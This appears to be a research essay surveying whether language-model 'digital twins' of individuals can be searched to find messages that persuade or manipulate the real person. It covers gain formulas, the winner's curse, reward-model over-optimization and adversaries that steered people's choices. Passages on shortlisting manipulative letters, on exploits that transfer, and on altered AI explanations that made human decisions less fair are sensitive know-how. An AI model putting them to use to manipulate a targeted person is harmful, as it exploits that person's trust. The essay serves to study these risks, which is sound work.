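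In a study of news sharing, researchers had 300 people and their simulated twins rate articles that varied in five features, including headline, source and number of likes. Slightly under half the people preferred an article with 2,000 likes to one with 20, which is roughly what would happen if they ignored the number. More than 99 per cent of the twins preferred the one with 2,000. Yet when the researchers asked the twins directly, they rated likes as the least important of the five features. Someone using these twins to make an article more shareable would spend money on likes that the real readers don't care about.

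In Park and colleagues' economic games, the twins played more selfishly than people, favouring the choices that earn the player most. Using interviews and surveys made no measurable difference to this, and lowered the correlation with people's choices to between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.56 for demographics alone. Fine-tuning a model on the participants' own data made it too generous instead. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how far they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

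### Arguments from a chatbot

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested persuasion more directly. It compared 1,129 real Americans with 1,129 simulated participants, each given one real person's background and traits, and with 1,200 invented characters. Participants in all three groups either read a fixed text about climate change and plastic or talked to a chatbot for up to five rounds, and answered the same questions before and after. The table gives some of the average changes in their answers as percentages of the scale.

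| | Real people | Simulated participants | Invented characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to behave more sustainably | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

Real people barely changed after a short chat, while the simulated participants changed three to sixteen times as much. The simulated participants' reports of how much single-use plastic they had used also shifted by about a fifth of the scale. A chat can't change what somebody has already used, and real people's reports stayed almost exactly the same. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the simulated participants were giving socially desirable answers.

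The team had tested seven persuasion strategies in simulation on 15,000 invented characters and kept the four that worked best. Only one of the four had a detectable effect on real people. Asking them to picture their future selves slightly raised their intentions when the chatbot also tailored the conversation to them.

The simulation showed no sign of ranking the four strategies correctly either. Across the strategies, the invented characters' average climate beliefs after the intervention correlated at −0.89 with real people's, though with only four strategies that could easily be chance. But a searcher usually has to choose between similar messages, which is harder than telling intrusive advertising from no advertising.

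These simulated participants had much less detailed records than twins with two-hour interviews, and using real people's traits brought the results closer to the human ones. More detailed twins might therefore do better, but they might also err in the other direction, as Peng and colleagues' twins did when they argued against their own view of a basic income. The topic may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because most people would call greener behaviour admirable, while a basic income divides opinion. Because the error can go in either direction, a searcher can't correct for it by scaling every effect down by the same amount.

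### Messages for individual smokers

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, predicted individuals' ratings rather than only group averages. They used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, each of whom had rated ten messages about quitting from a pool of 124. The smokers rated the quality of each message's content and how much it would help them cope with cravings and quit. Each smoker's digital twin received a profile of the smoker and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three.

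On a five-point scale, the best twins predicted the exact rating 45 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Language models without the person's earlier ratings were right at most 39 per cent of the time, and conventional statistical models at most 38 per cent. When the researchers reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time.

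Much of this advantage could come from the person signal, a general tendency to rate high or low. Some smokers probably call nearly everything very helpful, and seven ratings are enough to show that. The statistical models learned from the same ratings, but they predicted from characteristics such as age and cigarettes smoked per day, not from the smoker's own earlier ratings, so the comparison was uneven. A better test would compare the twins with a baseline that always predicts the smoker's average rating, but the paper doesn't report one. We therefore can't tell how well the twins captured which messages suited which smoker.

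The messages the twins scored highest also got better ratings from people than randomly chosen ones did, and their ratings were within half a point of those for the best possible selection. This mostly shows that the twins' scores can identify messages that smokers in general like.

A rating is an opinion about a message, and a smoker might rate a message highly and still smoke. Han and colleagues cite a review linking such ratings to later changes in beliefs, intentions and smoking, but they acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture a message's effect on behaviour.

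### Ψ-Bench and its judge

The most encouraging comparison comes from *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how well language models persuade simulated people. To check the simulations, five real people wrote descriptions of themselves and debated a language model on several topics. Simulated versions of the five, made from those descriptions, debated the same model on the same topics. There were 50 conversations in all. Another language model read each transcript and rated, on a nine-point scale, how far the first model had influenced the person, real or simulated. Scores averaged 4.94 for the real people and 4.77 for the simulated ones, and the rank correlation between paired conversations was 0.45.

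The judge is good at recognising persuasion in a transcript. The researchers tested it on debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. By their measure, the judge would score a successful debate higher than an unsuccessful one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A second test suggests that much of that success came from people's own final comments, in which they often say whether they have changed their minds. The researchers removed the real person's last comment from each debate and had a simulated version of the person write a replacement. The judge's figure fell to 66.9 per cent. With no information about the person, it was 60.5 per cent. The simulated versions were much worse at predicting those final comments.

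Still, 66.9 per cent is better than guessing, and few other studies check whether a simulated individual changes their mind when the real one did. Information about the person improved the prediction by 6.4 points. However, the debates are old public posts, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

The close averages in the check with five people are weaker evidence. The researchers didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after the debate, so a participant who wrote "good point" out of politeness could score as high as one who changed their mind. DeepSeek-v3.2 both played the simulated people and judged them. The correlation of 0.45 could arise because some topics are easier to argue than others, even if the simulation reflected nothing about the five individuals.

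Ψ-Bench also reports that giving the persuader a full profile of the simulated person raised its influence score by an average of 18 per cent. But the simulated person is a language model following that same profile, so the persuader had the instructions that governed its target's behaviour, which nobody has for a real person.

### What a text record leaves out

A twin's record stays the same between trials, but its original may be tired, cheerful or distracted when the message arrives. Han, Devkota and colleagues list passing mood, context, attention and mental load as likely reasons for their prediction errors. A searcher could tell the twin that it is tired, but Peng and colleagues' twins reacted too little to imagined time pressure and too much to an imagined sore foot, so there is no reason to trust a twin's imagined tiredness. The searcher would also have to guess what state the original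 will be in. They could look for a message that works on the twin in every state, but this would rule out messages that work only when the person is, for example, tired or distracted.

These studies also leave out relationships. The influence came from researchers, printed messages or a chatbot, none of which meant anything to the participants personally. People respond differently to a request from a sister. A participant might mention the sister in an interview, but the interview is unlikely to record which of her requests would seem normal and which would prompt a worried phone call.

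A twin also has nothing to lose. A man who agrees to lend £2,000 may worry about it later and change his mind, but the simulation ends once his twin agrees. People also respond differently when they are approached a second time. Ψ-Bench ran some of its debates for six rounds and found that weaker persuaders began to repeat themselves, but this did not always lower their influence score. A real person might have become irritated and stopped listening.

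Some of this can go into the prompt. In games with several steps, Park and colleagues gave their twins short written descriptions of what had happened so far. A searcher could describe last week's phone call in the same way, but would have to guess what the original remembered of it and whether it had made them suspicious.

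## What does an optimizer find when it searches an imperfect simulation?

A faulty twin can still be worth searching. Suppose a searcher tries 1,000 letters on a twin and sends the original whichever one moved the twin furthest. The twin will have put many letters in the wrong order, but if its reactions bear any relation to the original's, the winning letter should do better than one picked at random. A formula from statistics estimates how much better:

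expected gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

The gain is how much further the winning input moves the original than an average candidate would. ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the candidates, between an input's effect on the twin and its effect on the original. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects on the original, which is large if some candidates work much better on that person than others. N is the number of candidates. m(N) is the largest of N random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averaged over many repetitions.

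| N | 2 | 12 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(N) | 0.56 | 1.63 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 4.86 |

On average, the winner's score on the twin is m(N) standard deviations above the mean score. The original's reaction to the winner is, on average, only ρ·m(N) standard deviations above its own mean, because the twin tracks the original imperfectly. Multiplying by σ converts this to points on the scale used to measure the reaction.

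Extra computing power therefore adds little to the gain. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the gain by only a quarter, whereas doubling ρ doubles the gain.

### What 10,000 simulated trials are worth

Suppose a twin predicts reactions to inputs as well as the twins Ahn and colleagues studied predicted survey answers. Those twins recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.32. Searching 10,000 candidates would then gain 0.32 × 3.85, or about 1.2σ.

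Trials on the real person are imperfect too, because every reaction is partly noise. In the same data, people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the signal, a ρ of about 0.76. Trying a dozen inputs on the person and keeping the best would gain 0.76 × 1.63, which is again about 1.2σ. So 10,000 simulated trials gain about as much as a dozen real ones, and a million gain about as much as 30.

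A dozen trials that the target never notices would help a stranger who expects only one chance much more than they would help a colleague who sees the target every day.

The exchange rate depends heavily on the subject. The next table applies the same calculation to two groups of questions from the survey.

| Questions | ρ for the twin | Gain from 10,000 simulated trials | Real trials needed for the same gain |
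|---|---|---|---|
| All 49 | 0.32 | 1.2σ | About 12 |
| Own support for ten policies | 0.49 | 1.9σ | About 50 |
| The 29 not about policies | 0.09 | 0.3σ | Fewer than 2 |

On the 29 questions in the last row, most of which are closer to attempts at influence, trying two inputs on the real person would beat trying 10,000 on the twin.

The gain also depends on σ. In the survey, the standard deviation of the person-by-item signal was about 19 points on a 100-point scale, so 1.2σ would be about 23 points. But opinions vary between people by much more than most messages can change them. If σ for a set of letters were 2 points, the same search would gain 2.4 points. None of the studies described so far measured σ for different messages tried on one person.

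### Where the calculation could go wrong

The biggest assumption, which is unproven, is that a twin that accurately predicts survey answers will also accurately predict susceptibility. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares how people and language models revise their views after reading other people's comments in an online debate. The models changed their stance more often than people did, but in smaller steps. They also failed to predict which comments people would rank as most convincing, and a searcher needs that ranking.

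The formula also assumes that effects follow a bell curve, with many inputs working slightly and a few working well, but exploits may not be distributed this way. Suppose two of the 10,000 candidates work on a man and the rest do nothing. If the twin scores one of the two at two standard deviations above average, about 230 useless candidates will still score higher, and the searcher would send one of those instead.

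Finally, the formula treats the candidates as separate random draws. A searcher could take the best letter, alter it, test the new versions and repeat. This usually reaches high scores much faster than random sampling, but it also moves away from ordinary letters faster, so the twin's measured accuracy soon stops applying.

### Why the winners would work on other people too

An input can score well on a woman's twin because it works on most people or because it works on her in particular. Twins are much better at predicting what works on most people. In the survey data of Ahn and colleagues, the twins' average answers to different questions correlated at 0.69 with people's average answers. The correlation was only 0.32 for the person-by-item signal, which is how an individual's answers to particular questions depart from the general pattern.

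Suppose an optimizer searches for the input that a twin scores highest, and half the variance in the twin's scores comes from differences in the inputs' general appeal and half from this twin's departures from the average twin. In the survey, the person-by-item signal had a variance of 371, compared with 226 for the questions' average answers, so there was more individual than shared variation to exploit. Even so, about 63 per cent of the expected gain from the search would come from the winning input's general appeal. That share would be about 86 per cent if ρ for the individual part were 0.09 instead of 0.32.

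A searcher could get the shared part without a twin by trying the inputs on strangers. For 1,567 participants in the 19 new studies, Ahn and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how one person's answers would vary from question to question. The twin's answers had an average correlation of 0.350 with the person's, while the average answers of everyone else had a correlation of 0.415. A search using strangers' average reactions would therefore have beaten a search on the twin, even though the target was one particular person. The twin's advantage is that it removes the need to show thousands of inputs to strangers.

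The website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) uses those experiments to make a similar comparison between a panel of ten simulated personas and a model told only to act as a generic reader. Both methods used the same number of scores. The panel ranked the headlines worse, according to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026). The personas weren't simulations of specific real people, but the result shows that adding personal detail to a prompt can make a ranking worse.

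Better descriptions of users may help. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that a simulator fills gaps in a user's description with generic behaviour. They had a model describe a real user from one conversation, simulated that conversation, compared the result with the original and revised the description. After ten rounds, the similarity between real and simulated users, as scored by another language model, rose from 3.41 to 6.10 on a ten-point scale. The revisions used the same conversation that the simulator was trying to reproduce, but the descriptions also improved simulations of new tasks, so some of the detail was about the user and not just that conversation.

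### The winner's curse

The company that bids most for an oilfield is often the one that has overestimated its value the most. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it applies to any search that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates. The letter with the best score from the twin got that score partly because it is good and partly because the twin's estimate is too high.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a way to calculate the overestimate. It studies reward models, which are language models trained to score answers as human raters would. If each score is the true value plus unrelated noise, the real share of a high score's margin above average equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If this share, ρ², is a tenth, a letter that scores 30 points above average with the twin should score about 3 points above average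 with the real person. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumption about noise to relate a reward model's accuracy to the true reward lost by optimizing against it.

A searcher who knew ρ could correct for this by expecting less. With this kind of noise, further searching still helps, because the winner's true value keeps rising, though more slowly than its score. But in the 2022 experiments, the true value eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Simple bell-curve noise can't explain this pattern, which is called over-optimization.

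*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four things that can happen to the true value as a search intensifies. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain much of this by looking only at the top of the ranking. They write the average true value of the winner as

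V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du

Here u is a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true value of candidates at that position. The term N × uᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's position, which concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. So more searching can make the winner worse on average only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some candidates are worse on average than those scoring just below them.

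Whether that happens depends on how the errors in the scores are distributed.

| Errors in the scores | True value of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with large errors more common | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, with enormous errors not especially rare | Eventually returns to the average candidate's |
| Normal, but largest for bad candidates | Can end below a random choice |

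When a simulation's errors are heavy-tailed, enormous errors are fairly common. A very high score is then more likely to come from one enormous error than from an excellent candidate with a moderate error, so the searcher can no longer learn anything about the candidate from the score.

The last row seems the most worrying for twins. A language model probably reacts fairly steadily to ordinary letters and erratically to very strange ones, most of which would only puzzle a real reader. With enough strange letters among the candidates, some will score very high by chance. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the scores ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83 per cent of the time, but the search still went wrong.

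Such failures were rare on real answers, and all of them were in programming. The researchers tested learned reward models on sets of 32 answers to each question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), by contrast, reports the typical rise and fall as a reward model picks the best of an increasing number of answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that a scorer choosing a robot's actions increasingly picks ones it has scored too high as the number of candidates grows.

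I take little comfort from the rarity of failures in sets of 32. With 10,000 candidates, the winner has a nearly two-in-three chance of coming from the top 0.01% of possible scores. A test on 49 survey questions, or even 1,000, would probably miss a flaw that affects only those inputs. Gui and colleagues' method can detect such flaws and suggest when to stop searching, but it requires the true values of some candidates, which for a twin means finding out how the real person reacts to them.

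### Inputs that work only on the model

Some high-scoring inputs might have nothing to do with the real person. For example, a letter could include text that makes the language model stop following its instructions to imitate the person and give whatever answer the searcher wants, while the real person would only find the letter strange.

But inputs that exploit one model sometimes work on another. Security researchers often test an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, without access to its internal workings. They train a substitute on the same task, find small changes to a picture that make the substitute mislabel it, and try the altered picture on the real target. The target often mislabels it too. This is called transfer, and it happens largely because models trained on similar data rely on similar features of the pictures.

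A twin is a substitute model for a person, so the person might share its weaknesses. Language models learn from human writing and might pick up some human weaknesses from it. If an argument works on many different models because it resembles arguments that people find convincing, it may well work on people.

The analogy is weak in other respects. Two image classifiers often have similar designs and training data, whereas a language model and a brain don't. An attacker can usually send the target classifier thousands of pictures to improve the substitute, and check afterwards whether the attack worked, but a searcher can't practise on a person in this way.

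Transfer also tends to favour universal exploits, or at least ones that work on a large group, over the individual-specific exploits that someone targeting a particular person wants. An altered picture transfers between two models because they share a weakness. By the same reasoning, an input that transfers from a language model to a man probably relies on something he shares with the people whose writing trained the model. An exploit specific to him would transfer only if the twin had learned his peculiarity from his record.

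### Assistants trained on simulated users

Companies already optimize AI assistants against simulated people for ordinary tasks such as helping users write. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the improvements carry over to real users. They trained copies of one small assistant on conversations with different simulated users. Two language models scored the conversations, and reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusted each copy towards behaviour that scored well.

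One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Another was trained further on real people's messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers then tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't practised on. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the simulator based on real users |
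|---|---|---|---|
| The role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The simulator based on real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second simulator based on other real conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player improved by 20 points on that simulator but only 12 on the others. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users improved by at least 20 points on all three.

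Then 283 people each used two of the assistants side by side for a writing task and chose the better reply at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original 50.6 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the other trained assistant to the original 58.1 per cent of the time. So a 20-point gain in simulation could become a modest gain or no detectable gain with real users, depending on the simulator. Some of the shrinkage may come from switching from model judges to human ones, because training could also have taught the assistants to write replies that the two scoring models rate highly.

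Most twins resemble the role-player, since they are ordinary language models following a description. Adding personas to the role-player and starting its conversations with real users' opening messages produced better assistants on a separate test that used real conversations. Using a larger model made a clear difference for the simulator based on real users, but not for the role-player.

Training twins on human data may make a search more successful on people in general without making it better at finding one person's weaknesses. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned how users in general behave and was not asked to imitate a particular user. Fine-tuning twins on survey answers made them worse at matching individuals.

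*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks, in which each played a customer dealing with an AI agent for an airline or a shop. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed approach, where people would complain. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. More capable models weren't reliably closer to people.

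An optimizer that practises on such customers never has to learn to deal with an annoyed one. Simulation errors don't always make the agent look better, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

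Optimizing against a simulated audience can work, though. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes a model trained to write product descriptions that appealed to simulated customers. Real people saw its descriptions beside the untrained model's and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, which is very unlikely to be chance. A single product description gives a simulation fewer chances to go wrong than a long conversation does, which may be why this worked when the role-player didn't. The participants weren't spending money, and the descriptions were meant to appeal to customers in general rather than to a specific person.

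### Checking with several models

A searcher could build twins of the same person from several different language models and keep only inputs that work on all of them, which should remove many that exploit a fault in just one model. Gui and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimization in some cases.

Averaging the scores of several twins helps more when the models make different mistakes. Suppose a searcher averages the scores of three twins, each with a ρ of 0.32. If their errors are unrelated, ρ rises to about 0.50, and 10,000 simulated trials are equivalent to more than a hundred real ones, compared with a dozen for a single twin. If the scores of any two twins correlate at 0.7, ρ rises only to 0.36, and the same search is equivalent to fewer than 20 real trials.

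These models seem likely to share mistakes, because they learn from much the same text and companies train them all to be helpful. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators from several companies were too cooperative. In Zhu, Hou and colleagues' *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), three models from different companies simulated drivers using a car assistant. In all three simulations, drivers who volunteered their preferences got better service than those who waited for the assistant to ask, but the difference ranged from 18 to 44 percentage points. Without a comparison with real drivers, we can't tell whether the models agreed because they were right.

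If all the models lack something, their agreement can't reveal it. Every twin of the woman who pays the £58 bill would reject it, so requiring the twins to agree would only make the searcher more confident that the bill won't work.

A related approach is to distrust unfamiliar inputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the score of any answer unlike the scorer's usual inputs, and reports that more searching then kept improving the results. This would remove many of the strange letters, along with any that really do work. Choosing at random among candidates, with better odds for higher scores, is simpler, but it helped the robots only modestly in the study of vision-language-action models.

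### Using the twin to make a shortlist

Companies mostly use simulations to decide what to test on real people. Zhu and colleagues describe twelve such projects with industry partners, on topics from subscription prices to contract wording, and present the results as ideas for later human studies. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) supports this use. It found that simulated writers were a poor imitation of people, with more extreme and more consistent styles, but were still useful for comparing algorithms and prompts.

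The formula suggests that a shortlist could help a searcher a great deal. If the searcher tries 10,000 inputs on a twin with a ρ of 0.32 and then tries the best ten on the person, the expected gain is about 2.2σ. Using the twin alone would gain 1.2σ, as would trying ten random inputs on the person. Reaching 2.2σ without the twin would take more than 200 trials on the person. The ten real trials also filter out inputs that only exploit the language model, since those will fail on the person.

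With a shortlist, the searcher has to approach the target ten times, and the calculation ignores any suspicion this arouses. The shortlist also leaves out anything the twin wrongly rejected, and its contents may depend on details of the simulation. When Zhu and colleagues removed the personas from a test of two versions of a contract, the version that had led by 17 percentage points fell behind by 16, although other changes to the prompt may have contributed.

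A company can avoid approaching any one customer repeatedly by trying its shortlist of letters on a few hundred others. This works well if the company wants a letter that most customers will answer, but it would lead the company to discard a letter that works on only one of them.

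## Has searching a model of people ever worked on real people?

Searching a model of people has worked on real people, though mostly in simple games and mostly with models of people in general rather than of one person. None of the models was a language model simulating a specific person. Researchers fitted small programs to records of how people had behaved in one task, searched those programs for ways to steer behaviour, and tested what they found on new participants in the same task.

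### Games against a hidden opponent

In the fullest example, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a program they call the adversary to steer people's choices. Training it directly on people was impractical because the training needs a huge number of trials and people respond slowly, so the researchers trained it on a model of people instead.

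First, they fitted a recurrent neural network to ordinary records of people playing a game. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, so it can predict a player's next choice from the game so far. They then froze this model and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding moves that steered the model towards the choices they wanted. Finally, the adversary played against new people.

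In the first game, players choose between two squares 100 times and win a cent whenever the chosen square pays. Before each round, the adversary sets whether each square will pay, with the goal of making players prefer one of them, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't make the target pay more often.

New players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. The model had chosen it 76.4 per cent of the time, so the effect on people was about three-quarters as large as the effect on the model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may have differed, which would explain some of the gap.

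Players saw only the result for the square they chose, and the adversary used this. It placed the target's rewards in rounds when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If a player started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly put rewards on the target more often. Some players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

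Finding this strategy took far more games than the researchers could have run with people. Just to pick the best adversary, they compared 162 versions over 2,000 simulated games each, or 324,000 games. Running those games with people would have cost about $130,000 at the 40 cents they paid each participant, before winnings.

They also trained an adversary against a model of Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives and mostly picks the one with the higher estimate. Psychologists have long used such programs to describe how people learn from rewards. The table shows how often each adversary got each model to choose the target.

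| Adversary trained against | Tested on the model of Q-learning | Tested on the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| The model of Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| The model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage against the other model. If a searcher had assumed that people learn like the textbook program, the strategy they found would have looked excellent in simulation but moved the model of people by 8 points instead of 26. However, the adversary that trained on 484 people's games did work on 157 other people, so people must play this game in much the same way.

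### Mistakes and trust

The second game tests whether people can stop themselves from acting. Players see 350 shapes in quick succession and must press the space bar for the common shape, which appears nine times in ten, but not for the rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players in the original data had made more mistakes. It still kept them spread out, because a player who sees several close together is likely to stay alert.

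In the third game, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 and the trustee returns 10 of the resulting 30, both end the round with 20. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee.

The researchers trained one trustee to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, especially to cautious investors, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second trustee, trained to leave both players with equal earnings, also began generously but later repaid in proportion to what the investor sent.

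| Game | People whose data trained the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, against an even split of 50% |
| Rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, selfish trustee | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned more than one repaying at random |
| Trust, fair trustee | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

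The selfish trustee comes closest to an exploit. Most investors would presumably object if they knew that it was generous early on to make its later meanness more profitable. Two extra mistakes with the shapes are a small effect, but the adversary could control almost nothing in that task.

All these models described people in general, but in the games with squares and money, the adversary also tracked what each player had done so far and adjusted to it. That makes it somewhat like a twin, except that it used the player's reactions to its own earlier moves, which are much more useful for predicting the next reaction than an interview about the player's life. With the shapes, the adversary had no information about the player.

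### A hunch did as well

The game with two squares came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition was meant to settle whether choices are better influenced by psychological principles, known as choice architecture, or by mathematical models, which the paper calls choice engineering. Teams submitted ways of assigning the 25 rewards to each square, and the organizers tried them on 3,521 people.

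The overall winner, an algorithm called RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), used no fitted model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. RaCaS placed rewards on the target square at regular intervals, which gradually lengthened, and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time.

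That is practically the same as the 70 per cent that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved under the same rules, although the two were never tested on the same group of players. The designers of RaCaS got the idea from watching colleagues try earlier designs. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the colleagues kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic". The designers guessed that people enjoy a pattern they can predict, and refined the algorithm through more lab tests.

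So a good guess and some willing colleagues did as well as hundreds of thousands of simulated games, as one would expect of a universal exploit. The simulated search's one advantage was that nobody had to think of the psychological principle first.

Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the competition. It reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a mathematical model that combines several habits of choice, and beat schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. The two accounts are compatible if the university means the part of the competition for schedules fixed in advance, because RaCaS adapted to each player during the game. Even in that part, CATIE's lead over the best intuitive schedule seems to have been slight. The designers of RaCaS also entered an intuitive fixed schedule, which drew players to the target about 64 per cent of the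 time, and *Behind RaCaS* reports no significant difference between it and the winning fixed schedule.

Reacting to the player therefore improved this team's result by about six points. Someone who uses a twin to develop a letter and then sends it is like the fixed schedule, because the letter can't change in response to the real person.

RaCaS also cost its players money. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by clicking at random. Players who split their choices fairly evenly won 28, while the rest won 24.6.

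Players varied in how strongly they favoured the target, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the spread was roughly a bell curve, about one player in eight did not favour it at all. A model of each player might have helped with those people. But each player played only once, so nobody knows how much of the variation would have recurred in a second game.

### Altered explanations

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied judgements about people and texts instead of games. Participants made these judgements with advice from an AI system. In one task, they read eight facts about a defendant and predicted whether he would reoffend within two years. The AI gave its own prediction and explained it by scoring how much each fact had counted for or against it.

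The researchers first recorded how people decided when shown ordinary explanations and randomly altered ones, with each person making 15 decisions. They trained a small neural network to predict each decision from the facts, the AI's prediction and the explanation. They then chose the decision they wanted and used the network to find changes to the explanation's scores that would make it more likely, repeating this step up to 100 times. They did not change the AI's prediction, and the altered scores still had to support it overall.

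One set of experiments was designed to make people's mistakes less fair. The altered explanations pushed participants towards predicting, for example, that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, or that men earned more than $50,000 a year and women did not. The table shows whether decisions became less fair than with ordinary explanations on at least one of two measures. One measure compares how often people wrongly said yes about each group, and the other compares how often they wrongly said no.

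| Decision | People used to fit the model | Model's accuracy | People shown altered explanations | Less fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person's income above $50,000? | 78 | 74% | 82 | Yes |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | 80 | 79% | 92 | Yes |
| Is this text biased? | 72 | 65% | 71 | Yes |
| Is this text toxic? | 42 | 76% | 65 | Possibly |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the fourth was borderline. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

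The models were not especially accurate. Each decision had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and assuming that people follow the AI's advice would probably have done better. But a model that was right 65 per cent of the time was still good enough to find explanations that shifted decisions. It was trained on about 1,100 decisions made by people other than those it was used on.

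Participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, clarity and how well they matched their own reasoning, along with their satisfaction and their trust in the AI. None of these ratings differed significantly between altered and ordinary explanations. Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally fail to detect the alterations, but there is no figure for how many people noticed something odd. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

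The same method also made participants more accurate in three of the four tasks when the researchers aimed it at the answer most likely to be correct, which they estimated by combining human and AI judgements. The exception was toxicity, where people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

Again, the model represented people in general. It used no information about the person making the decision, so everyone who saw the same case received the same altered explanation.

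### Who is easy to steer?

Researchers can still use a general model to identify which people are more susceptible. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied adversaries in a game with two options and in a task like the one with rare shapes. They replaced the usual recurrent networks with networks of only four internal units, few enough to map how the model's preferences change from one round to the next.

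Such a map contains fixed points, which are states the model settles into if the same thing keeps happening, such as choosing an option and winning nothing. With no manipulation, the fixed point for going unrewarded was at log-odds of −0.24, or a 44 per cent chance of choosing one particular option. Under the adversary it moved to +1.11, or 75 per cent, so the model was still likely to choose that option even after a run of failures.

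A large change in a fixed point can accompany a small change in behaviour. In the task with rare shapes, one fixed point moved from −2.81 to +1.32, equivalent to a change from 6 to 79 per cent. Yet in Dezfouli and colleagues' version of that task, the adversary caused only about two extra mistakes in 350 responses. A fixed point describes where the model would end up if one event kept repeating, which doesn't happen in a real session.

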